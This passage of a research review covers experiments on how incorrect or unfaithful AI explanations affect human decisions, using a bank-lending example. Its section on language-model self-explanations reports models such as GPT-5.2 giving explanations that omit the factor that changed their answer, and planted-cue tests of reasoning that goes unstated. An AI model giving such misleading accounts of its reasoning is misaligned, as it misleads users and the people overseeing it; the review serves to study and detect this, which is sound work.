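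But accuracy would level off here even without a threshold, because people who understand nothing still get half of the answers right by guessing. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points between 100% and 85%, and by 8.1 between 85% and 70%. Another drop of that size would have taken it to about 47%, which is worse than guessing. A steady decline to the level of guessing would look much the same as a threshold. The experiment shows that most of the understanding was lost by 70%, but not whether the loss was sudden or gradual. Testing more groups between 70% and 100%, as the researchers recommend, would help to settle this.

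#### What near-chance scores mean

The scores in the two lowest groups look much like guessing. Guessing on 20 curves would produce an average score of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual standard deviations were 13.1 points at 70% correctness and 12.5 at 55%. The average score at 70% correctness was slightly but reliably above 50%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 58%. At 55%, the interval was about 49% to 56%, which includes 50%.

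Every group saw highlighting, so these scores do not show whether faulty highlighting is worse than none. People without highlighting might also have scored about 50%. The misplaced colours may have given people no usable information, or may have drawn attention away from peaks people would otherwise have noticed. A group without explanations would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

Each person also saw the same level of correctness in training and in the test, so the results can't show whether faulty highlighting stopped people from learning the rule or from applying it. An officer who has learned how a model works from faithful explanations might cope with an occasional faulty one.

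A bank can't use 70% as a pass mark for its explainer, because the figure describes how much one highlighted stretch overlapped with the correct one. The usual tests of faithfulness, such as deletion, don't measure this overlap. Baer and colleagues note that it is unclear where current explainers would fall on their scale.

### Feeling that one understands

After the test, participants said whether they understood how the AI worked. At full correctness, 59% agreed or strongly agreed that they did, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. So about two in five people in the lowest groups felt they understood an AI whose decisions they could barely predict.

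Fewer people claimed to understand when the explanations were worse, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But between 100% and 70% correctness, the share claiming to understand fell by only about a third, from 59% to 40%, while the advantage over guessing fell by about three quarters. With around 50 people per group, the drop in claimed understanding is only borderline evidence of a real difference.

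The ratings were even less useful for identifying which people had understood. Participants' ratings of five statements about the explanations correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct, but most of the correlations were near zero when the explanations were less correct. In the fully correct group, the ratings rose somewhat with accuracy only among the 23 people who scored at least 80%. Among the other 28, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. These subgroups are small, and dividing people by their score can itself weaken a correlation. If the pattern holds, asking people whether they understand would be least informative for people with poor understanding.

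A person can also understand a faulty explanation well and still be wrong about the model. Some of the misplaced highlighting fell on the random part of the curve, where a participant might have noticed an upward trend. Someone who said that the AI looked for trends may have described the highlighting accurately, but the researchers marked the answer as wrong because trends did not determine the class. Similarly, a loan officer who keeps seeing "time in job" among the reasons for refusal may become confident that the model uses it, even though the model ignores it.

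Another 23 people across the four groups did not form a rule and described only the coloured areas, not the curve underneath. Six of them had seen fully correct explanations, so more faithful explanations would not have solved their problem.

### Wrong reasons for right advice

Other researchers have tested larger errors, using explanations that were plainly wrong. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 160 people identified the architectural styles of buildings. One group worked without AI support. The others received AI advice alone, with a correct explanation, or with an incorrect explanation. All participants then classified buildings without the AI.

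Incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy even when the advice was correct. This is a form of under-reliance, because people who receive correct advice can answer wrongly only by not following it. Incorrect explanations also impaired people's later work without the AI, and their accounts of how to tell the styles apart contained faulty reasoning.

The later test rules out one possible cause of the loss. Baer and colleagues point out that people might make worse decisions alongside an AI because a strange explanation makes them distrust its advice, even if they have learned nothing false. Such distrust can't explain why people later perform poorly without the AI, since they are no longer receiving its advice.

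A bank trainee who reads hundreds of lending recommendations from an AI system, each with reasons attached, may use the reasons to learn what makes a borrower risky. If the reasons are wrong, the trainee may make poor decisions when the system is down and may be less able to notice the system's mistakes.

#### Wrong about the task or wrong about the model

Spitzer and colleagues' explanations were wrong about architecture, which is different from being unfaithful to a model. Suppose a quirk in the bank's data has led its model to refuse applicants who apply on a Monday. A faithful explanation would give Monday as the reason, and a trainee who concluded from this that Monday applicants were riskier would learn something false about lending. An unfaithful explanation that cited high debts would misdescribe the model but teach the trainee something true about lending.

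In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the AI followed the rule that really determined the class, so an explanation that was unfaithful to the AI was also false about the task. In practice, an explanation can have one error without the other. The loss of unaided skill is therefore evidence about reasons that are false about the task, and it applies to unfaithful explanations only when the reasons they give are also false in this way.

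#### Novices and experts

People who know the subject can also use their own knowledge to judge the AI's advice. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* with 136 people whose experience in identifying birds varied. Participants first identified the bird in each photograph alone, then saw the AI's answer with either a written explanation or example photographs. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect explanations, so the researchers could compare each person's decisions under both conditions.

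According to Baer and colleagues' summary of the experiment, incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues report that the incorrect explanations led people without previous knowledge to rely on the AI inappropriately. An ornithologist may know how males and females of a species differ, where the birds live and when they migrate. If an explanation mentions the wrong markings, the ornithologist can ignore it and still judge the AI's answer, while a novice has little besides the photograph and the explanation.

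The researchers could randomly vary the explanations but not people's expertise. Experts may also have been misled less because they more often identified the bird correctly before seeing the AI's answer, and so had less reason to consult the explanation. Either way, the result suggests that an experienced loan officer is less likely to be misled by a false reason for a decision than the applicant who receives it in a letter.

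Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with logic puzzles. They paired accurate advice with misleading explanations, and the explanations influenced people's decisions. Participants can work through the logic of such puzzles themselves, so being able to check an explanation does not guarantee that people will.

### Do better scores mean better decisions?

Developers usually compare explainers by their scores on automatic tests, assuming that people will do better with an explainer that scores higher. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this assumption with 320 non-specialists. Participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. The classifier had mislabelled about two thirds of the photographs, half of those because the researchers had subtly altered the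 pixels to fool it.

Some people also saw a heatmap from one of two explainers, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. Others saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. Another group saw the three training photographs with the same label that were most similar to the one in question. The table shows the average share of correct decisions.

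| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from the object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The object finder served as a placebo, since its heatmaps contained no information about the classifier. For everyday objects and animals, people who saw real attributions did not do significantly better than those who saw the placebo. For dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than the placebo group, so an attribution that describes the classifier can be less useful than a heatmap unrelated to it.

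Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people made better decisions about photographs whose heatmaps had higher scores. They used three common scores, which measure how well a heatmap matches a box a person drew around the object. For GradCAM heatmaps of everyday objects and animals, the scores' correlations with people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22, which accounts for at most about 5% of the variation. In all other cases, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

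These scores don't measure faithfulness directly. If the classifier recognises a parrot partly by the leaves around it, a faithful heatmap highlights the leaves and gets a lower score. The weak correlations are therefore mainly evidence against scoring heatmaps by whether they cover the object.

The correlations may also understate the link. On average, only about two people saw each photograph with a given kind of heatmap, so the measured accuracy for one photograph was often 0%, 50% or 100%. This noise pushes the correlations towards zero. The researchers calculated them only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the correlations can't show whether a high-scoring heatmap helps people catch the classifier's mistakes.

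Two later experiments, which Baer and colleagues summarise, found no simple link either. Colin and colleagues asked people to learn from saliency maps how a classifier behaved and then to predict its output for new pictures. They found no clear relationship between the maps' measured correctness and how well people predicted, and on some data sets people did worse with the more correct explanations. Kares and colleagues compared three saliency methods using people's ratings, tests of their understanding and automatic scores, and no method came out best on all three.

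#### Why comparing explainers can't isolate faithfulness

Explainers differ in the visual complexity of their heatmaps as well as in faithfulness. If one highlights 40 small patches of a photograph and another highlights only five, people may do better with the second simply because its heatmaps are easier to read. Baer and colleagues suggest that such differences in complexity may explain Colin and colleagues' negative results.

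Nguyen and colleagues compared heatmaps from a single explainer, which keeps the style roughly constant, but the difficulty of the image could then affect both the heatmap's score and people's accuracy. A large dog in the middle of a photograph is easy for the explainer to locate and for a person to recognise, while a small, half-hidden dog may be harder for both. Scores and accuracy could therefore rise and fall together even if nobody looked at the heatmaps.

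The gap in faithfulness scores between explainers may also be too small to affect people. If two methods differ by a few hundredths, equal performance by their users is only weak evidence about whether larger differences matter.

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by moving only the highlighting. With a real model, researchers could make a faithful and an unfaithful version of each explanation, but they would first have to choose among faithfulness tests that can give conflicting results.

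### Do attributions help people catch AI errors?

A faithful explanation can reveal that a model relies on something obviously irrelevant, such as the snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. But attributions show which inputs influenced the model's output, not whether the output is right. If a model wrongly refuses a loan because it gives too much weight to a missed payment, the explanation will include the missed payment, which looks like a good reason.

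In most experiments with ordinary errors, explanations have brought little benefit. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked people to judge social media posts with the help of an unreliable model. Highlighting the words that influenced the model made the task less demanding, but had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how often they agreed with the model. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes a similar result by Alufaisan and colleagues for predictions of reoffending and income. The AI's predictions improved people's decisions, but adding LIME's explanations did not improve them further. The saliency maps in Chu and colleagues' experiment did not significantly improve guesses of people's ages either.

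#### Choosing the better model

A placebo can make people look better at spotting errors than they are. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), 796 people compared pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate. For each pair, participants saw both models' explanations of a listing and chose the model they thought would be more accurate.

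Each person saw bar charts from only one of four sources: SHAP, two linear models (ridge and lasso) whose own weights served as the explanation, and a placebo with random importance scores. All the charts had the same design. Half the people saw models that used 19 numerical features, and the rest saw models with eight additional features, most of them categorical. The table gives the share of answers that picked the better model.

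| Source of the importance scores | 19 features | Eight additional features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the additional features, people who saw SHAP's scores chose the better model 69.5% of the time, about 20 percentage points above chance. But the placebo group, who saw random scores, also did about 10 points better than chance, so only about half of the gain can be due to SHAP. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people in the placebo group may have picked the model with the smaller error on the listing they saw. This strategy would have been right for six of the ten listings with the additional features and five of the ten without them, which is close to the placebo results.

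The ridge and lasso explanations had no approximation error, because the displayed weights were the model's own. Yet when the models had the additional features, people who saw the ridge weights did worse than the placebo group, so faithfulness was not enough to help them choose. This result can't be attributed entirely to the explanations, because the ridge group judged ridge models while the SHAP group judged others. The task also differs from a loan officer's, since participants chose the better of two models, while a loan officer has to notice when one model is wrong about one applicant.

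#### Human and machine highlighting

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested whether people can catch individual wrong answers. Each of the 136 participants read eight short texts, with a question and an answer that supposedly came from an AI for each text. Half of the answers were wrong, and nobody was told how many. Some participants saw words highlighted by one of two attribution methods, integrated gradients or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Others saw words that people had highlighted to justify an answer, or only the answer marked in the text. Separate groups read written explanations, and two control groups received no explanation.

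People accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Those who saw highlighting from integrated gradients judged 81% of answers correctly, compared with 72% to 73% in the other highlighting groups and 79% among people who judged the same questions without highlighting. Differences between the groups were not significant.

Participants found the human highlighting more helpful than either attribution method, even though it came from people and so couldn't describe the AI's reasoning. They rated it 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale than integrated gradients, the method with which they answered most accurately. They also took longer to answer with integrated gradients. Pafla and colleagues speculate that its odd-looking highlighting made people check the text more carefully, which could explain the better accuracy.

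This idea needs a larger study. Most groups had only 15 people, and the researchers acknowledge that they could neither detect nor rule out small effects. They cite a review of nine experiments that found no significant benefit from adding explanations to AI advice. Estimated effects in such work can be as small as 0.07 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take about 3,200 people per group. The human highlighting also came with people's answers, so the wrong answers sometimes differed from those in the other groups.

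In this experiment, people who trusted the AI more made worse decisions (a correlation of −0.38), partly because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Someone who accepted every answer from an AI that made one mistake in ten would be right 90% of the time, so the correlation is poor evidence that trust would do as much harm with a more accurate AI.

### Harm from the explanation and harm from the advice

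Researchers can find out which losses come from wrong advice by measuring how people do with the same advice and no explanation. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to identify the causes. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays.

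| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The 11.3-point loss must come from the advice, because those clinicians saw no explanation. Adding an explanation recovered an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps were meant to expose the bias, but the study did not show that they helped.

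The reading experiment supports the same conclusion. Of participants' 290 mistakes, 261 (90%) consisted of accepting a wrong answer. People without explanations misjudged 24% of answers, and those with some kind of explanation or highlighting misjudged 27%, so most of these mistakes would probably have happened without them.

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 54.4% because of the misplaced highlighting. Participants could not have lost accuracy by following wrong advice, since the AI was always right and its answers were hidden during the test. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the harm also came from incorrect explanations of correct advice.

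Some harm arises only when wrong advice comes with an explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues altered photographs of dogs to fool a classifier, people who saw explanations tended to accept its wrong labels more often than those who saw only its confidence. The heatmaps usually highlighted a broad part of the dog's body without singling out any detail that distinguishes one breed from another. Such a heatmap may be faithful, so making it more accurate would not necessarily prevent the mistake.

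Either wrong advice or a faulty explanation from an AI can also make people worse at working without it. Spitzer and colleagues cite an experiment on medical diagnosis by Vicente and Matute, in which people picked up an AI's pattern of errors from its wrong advice. If a bank's officers become worse at judging applications alone, the bank should therefore check both the AI's recommendations and the reasons given for them.

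Which of the two harms is greater depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose officers accept half of all wrong recommendations, and faulty reasons lead them to reject an additional 10% of the right ones. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, officers make 10 mistakes by following wrong recommendations and 8 more because of faulty reasons. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and those rates stay the same, wrong recommendations cause 2.5 mistakes and faulty reasons cause 9.5.

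## Explanations written by language models

A bank could also ask a language model to assess each application and explain its decision in words. The model might reply, "Refuse. The debts are high for this income, and last year's missed payment suggests that the applicant is already struggling with them." This sounds more like a loan officer's explanation than a list of scores does. Text can also express things that a feature attribution can't, such as how two facts combine, and the loan officer can ask the model follow-up questions.

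A language model writes an explanation of a decision as it writes any other text, one word at a time, and no step checks the explanation against the computation that produced the decision. The explanation can therefore be fluent without matching that computation. SHAP's feature attribution scores can also be inaccurate, but SHAP calculates them by running the model with different features hidden.

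Some models write the explanation after the answer. Others write out their reasoning first, called a chain of thought, and then answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model takes its own earlier words as input, but it can still leave out something important. For example, a model might write only about an applicant's debts when the postcode on the form changed the decision.

A bank can also have a language model turn SHAP scores into prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Martens and colleagues in which general users found such prose more convincing than SHAP's own output in 93% of cases. Any errors in the scores carry over into the prose, and the language model may add its own.

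### Testing a written explanation

The usual tests for attributions need a ranking or a marked set of features, which a paragraph of text doesn't directly provide. Researchers can instead use a three-step form of forward simulation.

1. Record the model's answer and explanation for one case.
2. Change the case and record the new answer.
3. Ask a reader who has seen the explanation, but not the new answer, to predict it.

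| | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation leads the reader to expect a change** | The explanation passes. | The explanation overstates a factor or leaves out another that was enough by itself. |
| **The explanation leads the reader to expect no change** | The explanation leaves out something that mattered. | The explanation passes. |

In the simplified bank model, either high debts or a missed payment is enough for a refusal. If the explanation correctly cites the debts but omits the missed payment, a reader will expect an approval once the applicant has paid off the debts. The model will refuse again because of the missed payment.

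Readers can often predict the new answer without any explanation. If the applicant's debts double, anyone would expect another refusal. The tester therefore needs to know how well readers do when they see only the original case and answer.

### Do self-explanations help predict a model's behaviour?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on self-explanations, in which a model explains its own answer. They measured the share of a reader's mistakes that the explanation removes:

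$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the share of correct predictions, with or without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If readers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%. An NSG of 100% means readers predict perfectly with the explanations, and a negative NSG means the explanations made their predictions worse.

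The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The cases came from seven data sets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who leave their jobs. The researchers paired each case with another from the same data that differed in at most two features, which avoided artificial edits that describe impossible patients or applicants. They used 7,000 such pairs. Five language models served as the readers, including some of the 18 whose explanations were tested.

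Explanations from all 18 models raised the accuracy of the readers' predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11.0% to 36.5%, a measure called NSG. The conclusion was the same when the readers received chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model that answers partly at random is hard to predict however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

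Since all the readers were language models, the results don't show that loan officers would also predict better. A person may skim a paragraph that a language model processes in full, or may have knowledge of lending that the model lacks.

#### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation can help a reader without describing the model's own reasoning. Any sensible account of why an applicant looks risky might help the reader predict how a model will treat a similar applicant. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

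| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every model family, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. But explanations borrowed from other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a model's access to its own workings. A high NSG is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than the comparison with no explanation suggests. The self-explanations may still be accurate, since two models may weigh debts in much the same way, and an account of one would then largely fit the other.

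#### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five readers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the ten models whose rates they list. The smallest models had the highest rates. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these cases may reflect random answers rather than bad explanations.

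In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model swerved into the men, although a reader of its explanation would expect it to continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

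The explanation left out the sex of the victims, which a developer might suspect a model of hiding, but such factors were not the main source of misleading explanations. For predictions of income, misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in sex, race or age, but they were more common when the cases differed in education or occupation. For predictions about breast cancer, they were 1.83 times as likely when radiation therapy differed. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use relevant facts, rather than trying to conceal bias. They also note that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, so the results may not apply to a model that has one.

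#### Planted cues

Testers can also check directly for omissions. They run the model on a prompt with and without an added cue, such as "A colleague thinks we should refuse this one". If the cue turns an approval into a refusal and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out what changed the answer. According to Mayne and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, and two papers applied it to reasoning models in 2025, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen and colleagues.

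A planted cue can test whether a model's explanation is faithful only when the cue changes the model's answer, and such cues change newer models' answers less often. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

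A model can fail this test less often because the cue changes fewer of its answers, even if its explanations are no better. Suppose a cue changes 200 of an old model's 1,000 answers and 10 of a new model's 1,000, and each model fails to mention the cue in half of those cases. Omissions fall from 100 to 5, but the new model is just as likely as the old one to leave out a cue that influenced it.

The evidence from planted cues is compatible with the positive results from prediction tests. An explanation that correctly describes how a model treats debts will help readers predict its decisions for most pairs of applicants, even if it omits a colleague's remark that decided one of them. A bank can measure NSG to find out whether its explanations are useful on average, but to find out whether they ever omit a particular factor, it has to vary that factor deliberately.

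### Following advice that comes with a written explanation

Marusich and colleagues tested how such explanations affect people's decisions. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case. For each task, one group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of their 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

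Explanations affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03) but had no significant effect on their accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive had less effect, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

The researchers then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which suggests they could partly tell the difference. With explanations, this gap shrank. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they describe the pattern from a graph, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance.

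The pattern would help to explain why accuracy did not improve. GPT-4o was right in about 70% of cases. If people followed its right predictions 3 percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by 2.1 points. Following its wrong predictions 7 points more often would cancel out that gain. A smaller increase would leave a small gain in accuracy, which could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

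*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that participants became more accurate but did not show better judgement. The 240 participants decided whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
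| Right decisions overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The overall figures follow from the first two rows because three quarters of the advice was right. The increase in how often people followed the advice did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387). If the AI had been right only half of the time, the same changes would have raised the share of right decisions by 1.2 percentage points instead of 3.

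Neither experiment measured whether the explanations were faithful, and neither included a placebo explanation, so people may have responded to the reasons or just to the presence of a paragraph that sounded sensible. Both experiments found that people agreed with the AI more, but neither found clear evidence that they had become better at catching its mistakes.

### Trust in persuasive explanations of wrong answers

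*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on persuasive text. Its 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 for each question. Ten of the answers were right, and the explanations for the 30 wrong ones were designed to make them convincing.

The researchers measured what they call the trust miscalibration gap:

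$$\Delta T=\bar{T}_{\text{wrong}}-\bar{T}_{\text{right}}$$

The gap is the average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations minus the average trust in right answers with valid ones. People who could tell the answers apart perfectly would produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero means people trusted both equally, and a positive gap means they trusted the wrong answers more.

| Answers included | Trust when right | Trust when wrong | Gap |
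|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.75 | 4.38 | −0.37 |
| Person said they relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Person said they relied on their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | about 4.5 | 4.72 | about +0.2 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the second row, where the difference in trust between right and wrong answers could easily be due to chance. That row covers the roughly 65% of ratings that people said they based on the explanation, and leaves out ratings made on other grounds. Across all answers, people trusted the wrong ones less, but only by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

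The rows for difficulty and subject suggest that people are most at risk when they can't check an answer themselves. On easy questions, and in mathematics and logic, they often could. On hard questions and questions about medicine, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. An applicant who receives a refusal letter is closer to the second situation, because they can't check the bank's prediction.

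People also seem to have learned little from the errors. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, but average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 at the end.

The experiment can't show how much of this trust came from the persuasive wording, because nobody saw the wrong answers without an explanation. People might have given a wrong answer to a hard medical question nearly the same rating with no explanation. The answers also differed in both correctness and how they were explained, so the gap measures how well people told supported right answers from persuasive wrong ones, not the effect of persuasion alone. The participants were members of the public and of a university, and had less at stake than a doctor or loan officer would.

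### Seeing several answers to one question

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers and explanations, but most chat programs show only one response.

When two runs of LIME give different scores for the same model output, at least one set of scores must be inaccurate. But if a language model reasons in writing before it answers, each run can follow a different path, so two different explanations may each be faithful to their own run. If the model gives its answer first, the same computation produces that answer each time, so two explanations that name different main reasons can't both be right.

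Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, studied how people react to variation in a model's answers to the same question. They gave each of 19 participants one question and showed them a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and another ten with the similar passages highlighted. Participants' trust, measured by questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the three displays.

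This comparison is weak evidence about whether variation affects trust. With 19 people, it could reliably detect only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. The four questions also produced different amounts of variation. If ten consistent answers raised trust and ten contradictory ones lowered it, the average across questions would hardly change.

The interviews suggest that some participants trusted GPT-4 less when its answers contradicted one another and more when they agreed. After it gave contradictory answers to a logic puzzle about three women, one participant said that this made them think "it has no idea what it's talking about". When asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and why, it gave the same answer each time, and one participant said that they wouldn't even check it on Google.

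The Jupiter question comes close to a test of unstable explanations, because the answer stayed the same while the justification varied. Two of the five people who had this question noticed that the justifications differed in structure and focus. One of those two and another participant still took the repeated answer as a reason to trust the model. But the justifications mostly stressed different points rather than contradicting one another, so the instability was mild.

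Some participants did not treat disagreement as a warning. One thought varied answers showed how much the model knew, and others found the variation more human. On the question about work-life balance, one person liked having more suggestions to choose from.

Consistency between answers can also mislead. Of the ten answers to the logic puzzle that the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira, who is the wrong woman, and only two begin with Clarissa, so a reader who went with the majority would have got the puzzle wrong. Two of the eight go on to say that Clarissa has an elder brother, which contradicts their own opening. A reader could have caught that mistake by reading either explanation carefully, but not by only counting the answers.

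*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested reactions to agreement more rigorously. Alongside the overall advice on each car, some participants saw two separate verdicts, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Seeing that the verdicts agreed made participants follow the advice more, but seeing that they disagreed did not change participants' decisions.

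The separate verdicts made people follow right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but override wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). People had some reason to treat agreement as a good sign, since it often is one outside the experiment, but less reason to ignore disagreement. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. The results may differ because a contradiction within one text is harder to overlook than a difference between two verdicts.

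### Invalid references

AI search tools often add references to their answers. A reference gives the reader a way to check a claim, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Language models sometimes invent references or link to pages that don't exist.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether people notice invalid references. A representative sample of 4,927 American adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions about subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. Some saw answers without references, and others saw answers with references and links. The researchers randomly varied whether the references were valid or invalid (for example, invented or broken).

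References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend. The increase was about the same whether the references were valid or not. A large difference would probably have been detected, because the experiment was far larger than most in this field and each person in the reference group could see both valid and invalid ones.

People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw none, but their trust did not depend on whether the links worked. Most people may have clicked on too few links to notice the broken ones, or they may have judged the answer by its content and treated a broken link as a minor fault. A participant in an experiment also has less reason to check a source than someone deciding whether to get vaccinated.

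References raised trust more among people with less education and among those who did not work in technology. The increase was significant for questions about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six questions.

Readers can often catch an invalid reference in AI-written text by opening the link, which makes it one of the easier errors to find. An unfaithful explanation is harder to catch because the reader would have to change the input, run the model again and compare the new answer with what the explanation had led them to expect.

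## Reducing explanation errors and telling users about them

Few users can detect explanation errors themselves, so the team building a system has to look for them before release. It can start by reducing random variation, which changes little for users. It can then check individual explanations, withhold unreliable ones, and tell users about any remaining uncertainty.

### Averaging several runs

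Averaging reduces errors that vary at random from run to run. The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the average over a very large number of runs. If the errors of separate runs are independent, averaging n runs divides the standard error by √n. Averaging four runs therefore reduces the standard error of the bank's score from 0.04 to 0.04/√4 = 0.02.

Whether 0.02 is small enough depends on how far apart the features' scores are. Suppose the scores for an applicant's debts and a missed payment would converge to 0.30 and 0.25, a gap of 0.05. Both scores have errors, so the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one score if the errors are independent. The table gives the chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order, assuming normally distributed errors.

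| Runs averaged | Standard error of each score | Standard error of the gap | Wrong order if the gap is 0.05 | Wrong order if the gap is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.057 | 19% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.028 | 4% | 36% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.014 | under 0.1% | 24% |

Four runs are nearly enough to settle the order when the gap is 0.05, but they make little difference when it is 0.01. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of retrained models that keeps the chance of a wrong order at 5%, and the same arithmetic applies to reruns:

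$$n=\frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the true gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gap in a single run. In the example, the bank needs 4 runs for a gap of 0.05 and 87 for a gap of 0.01.

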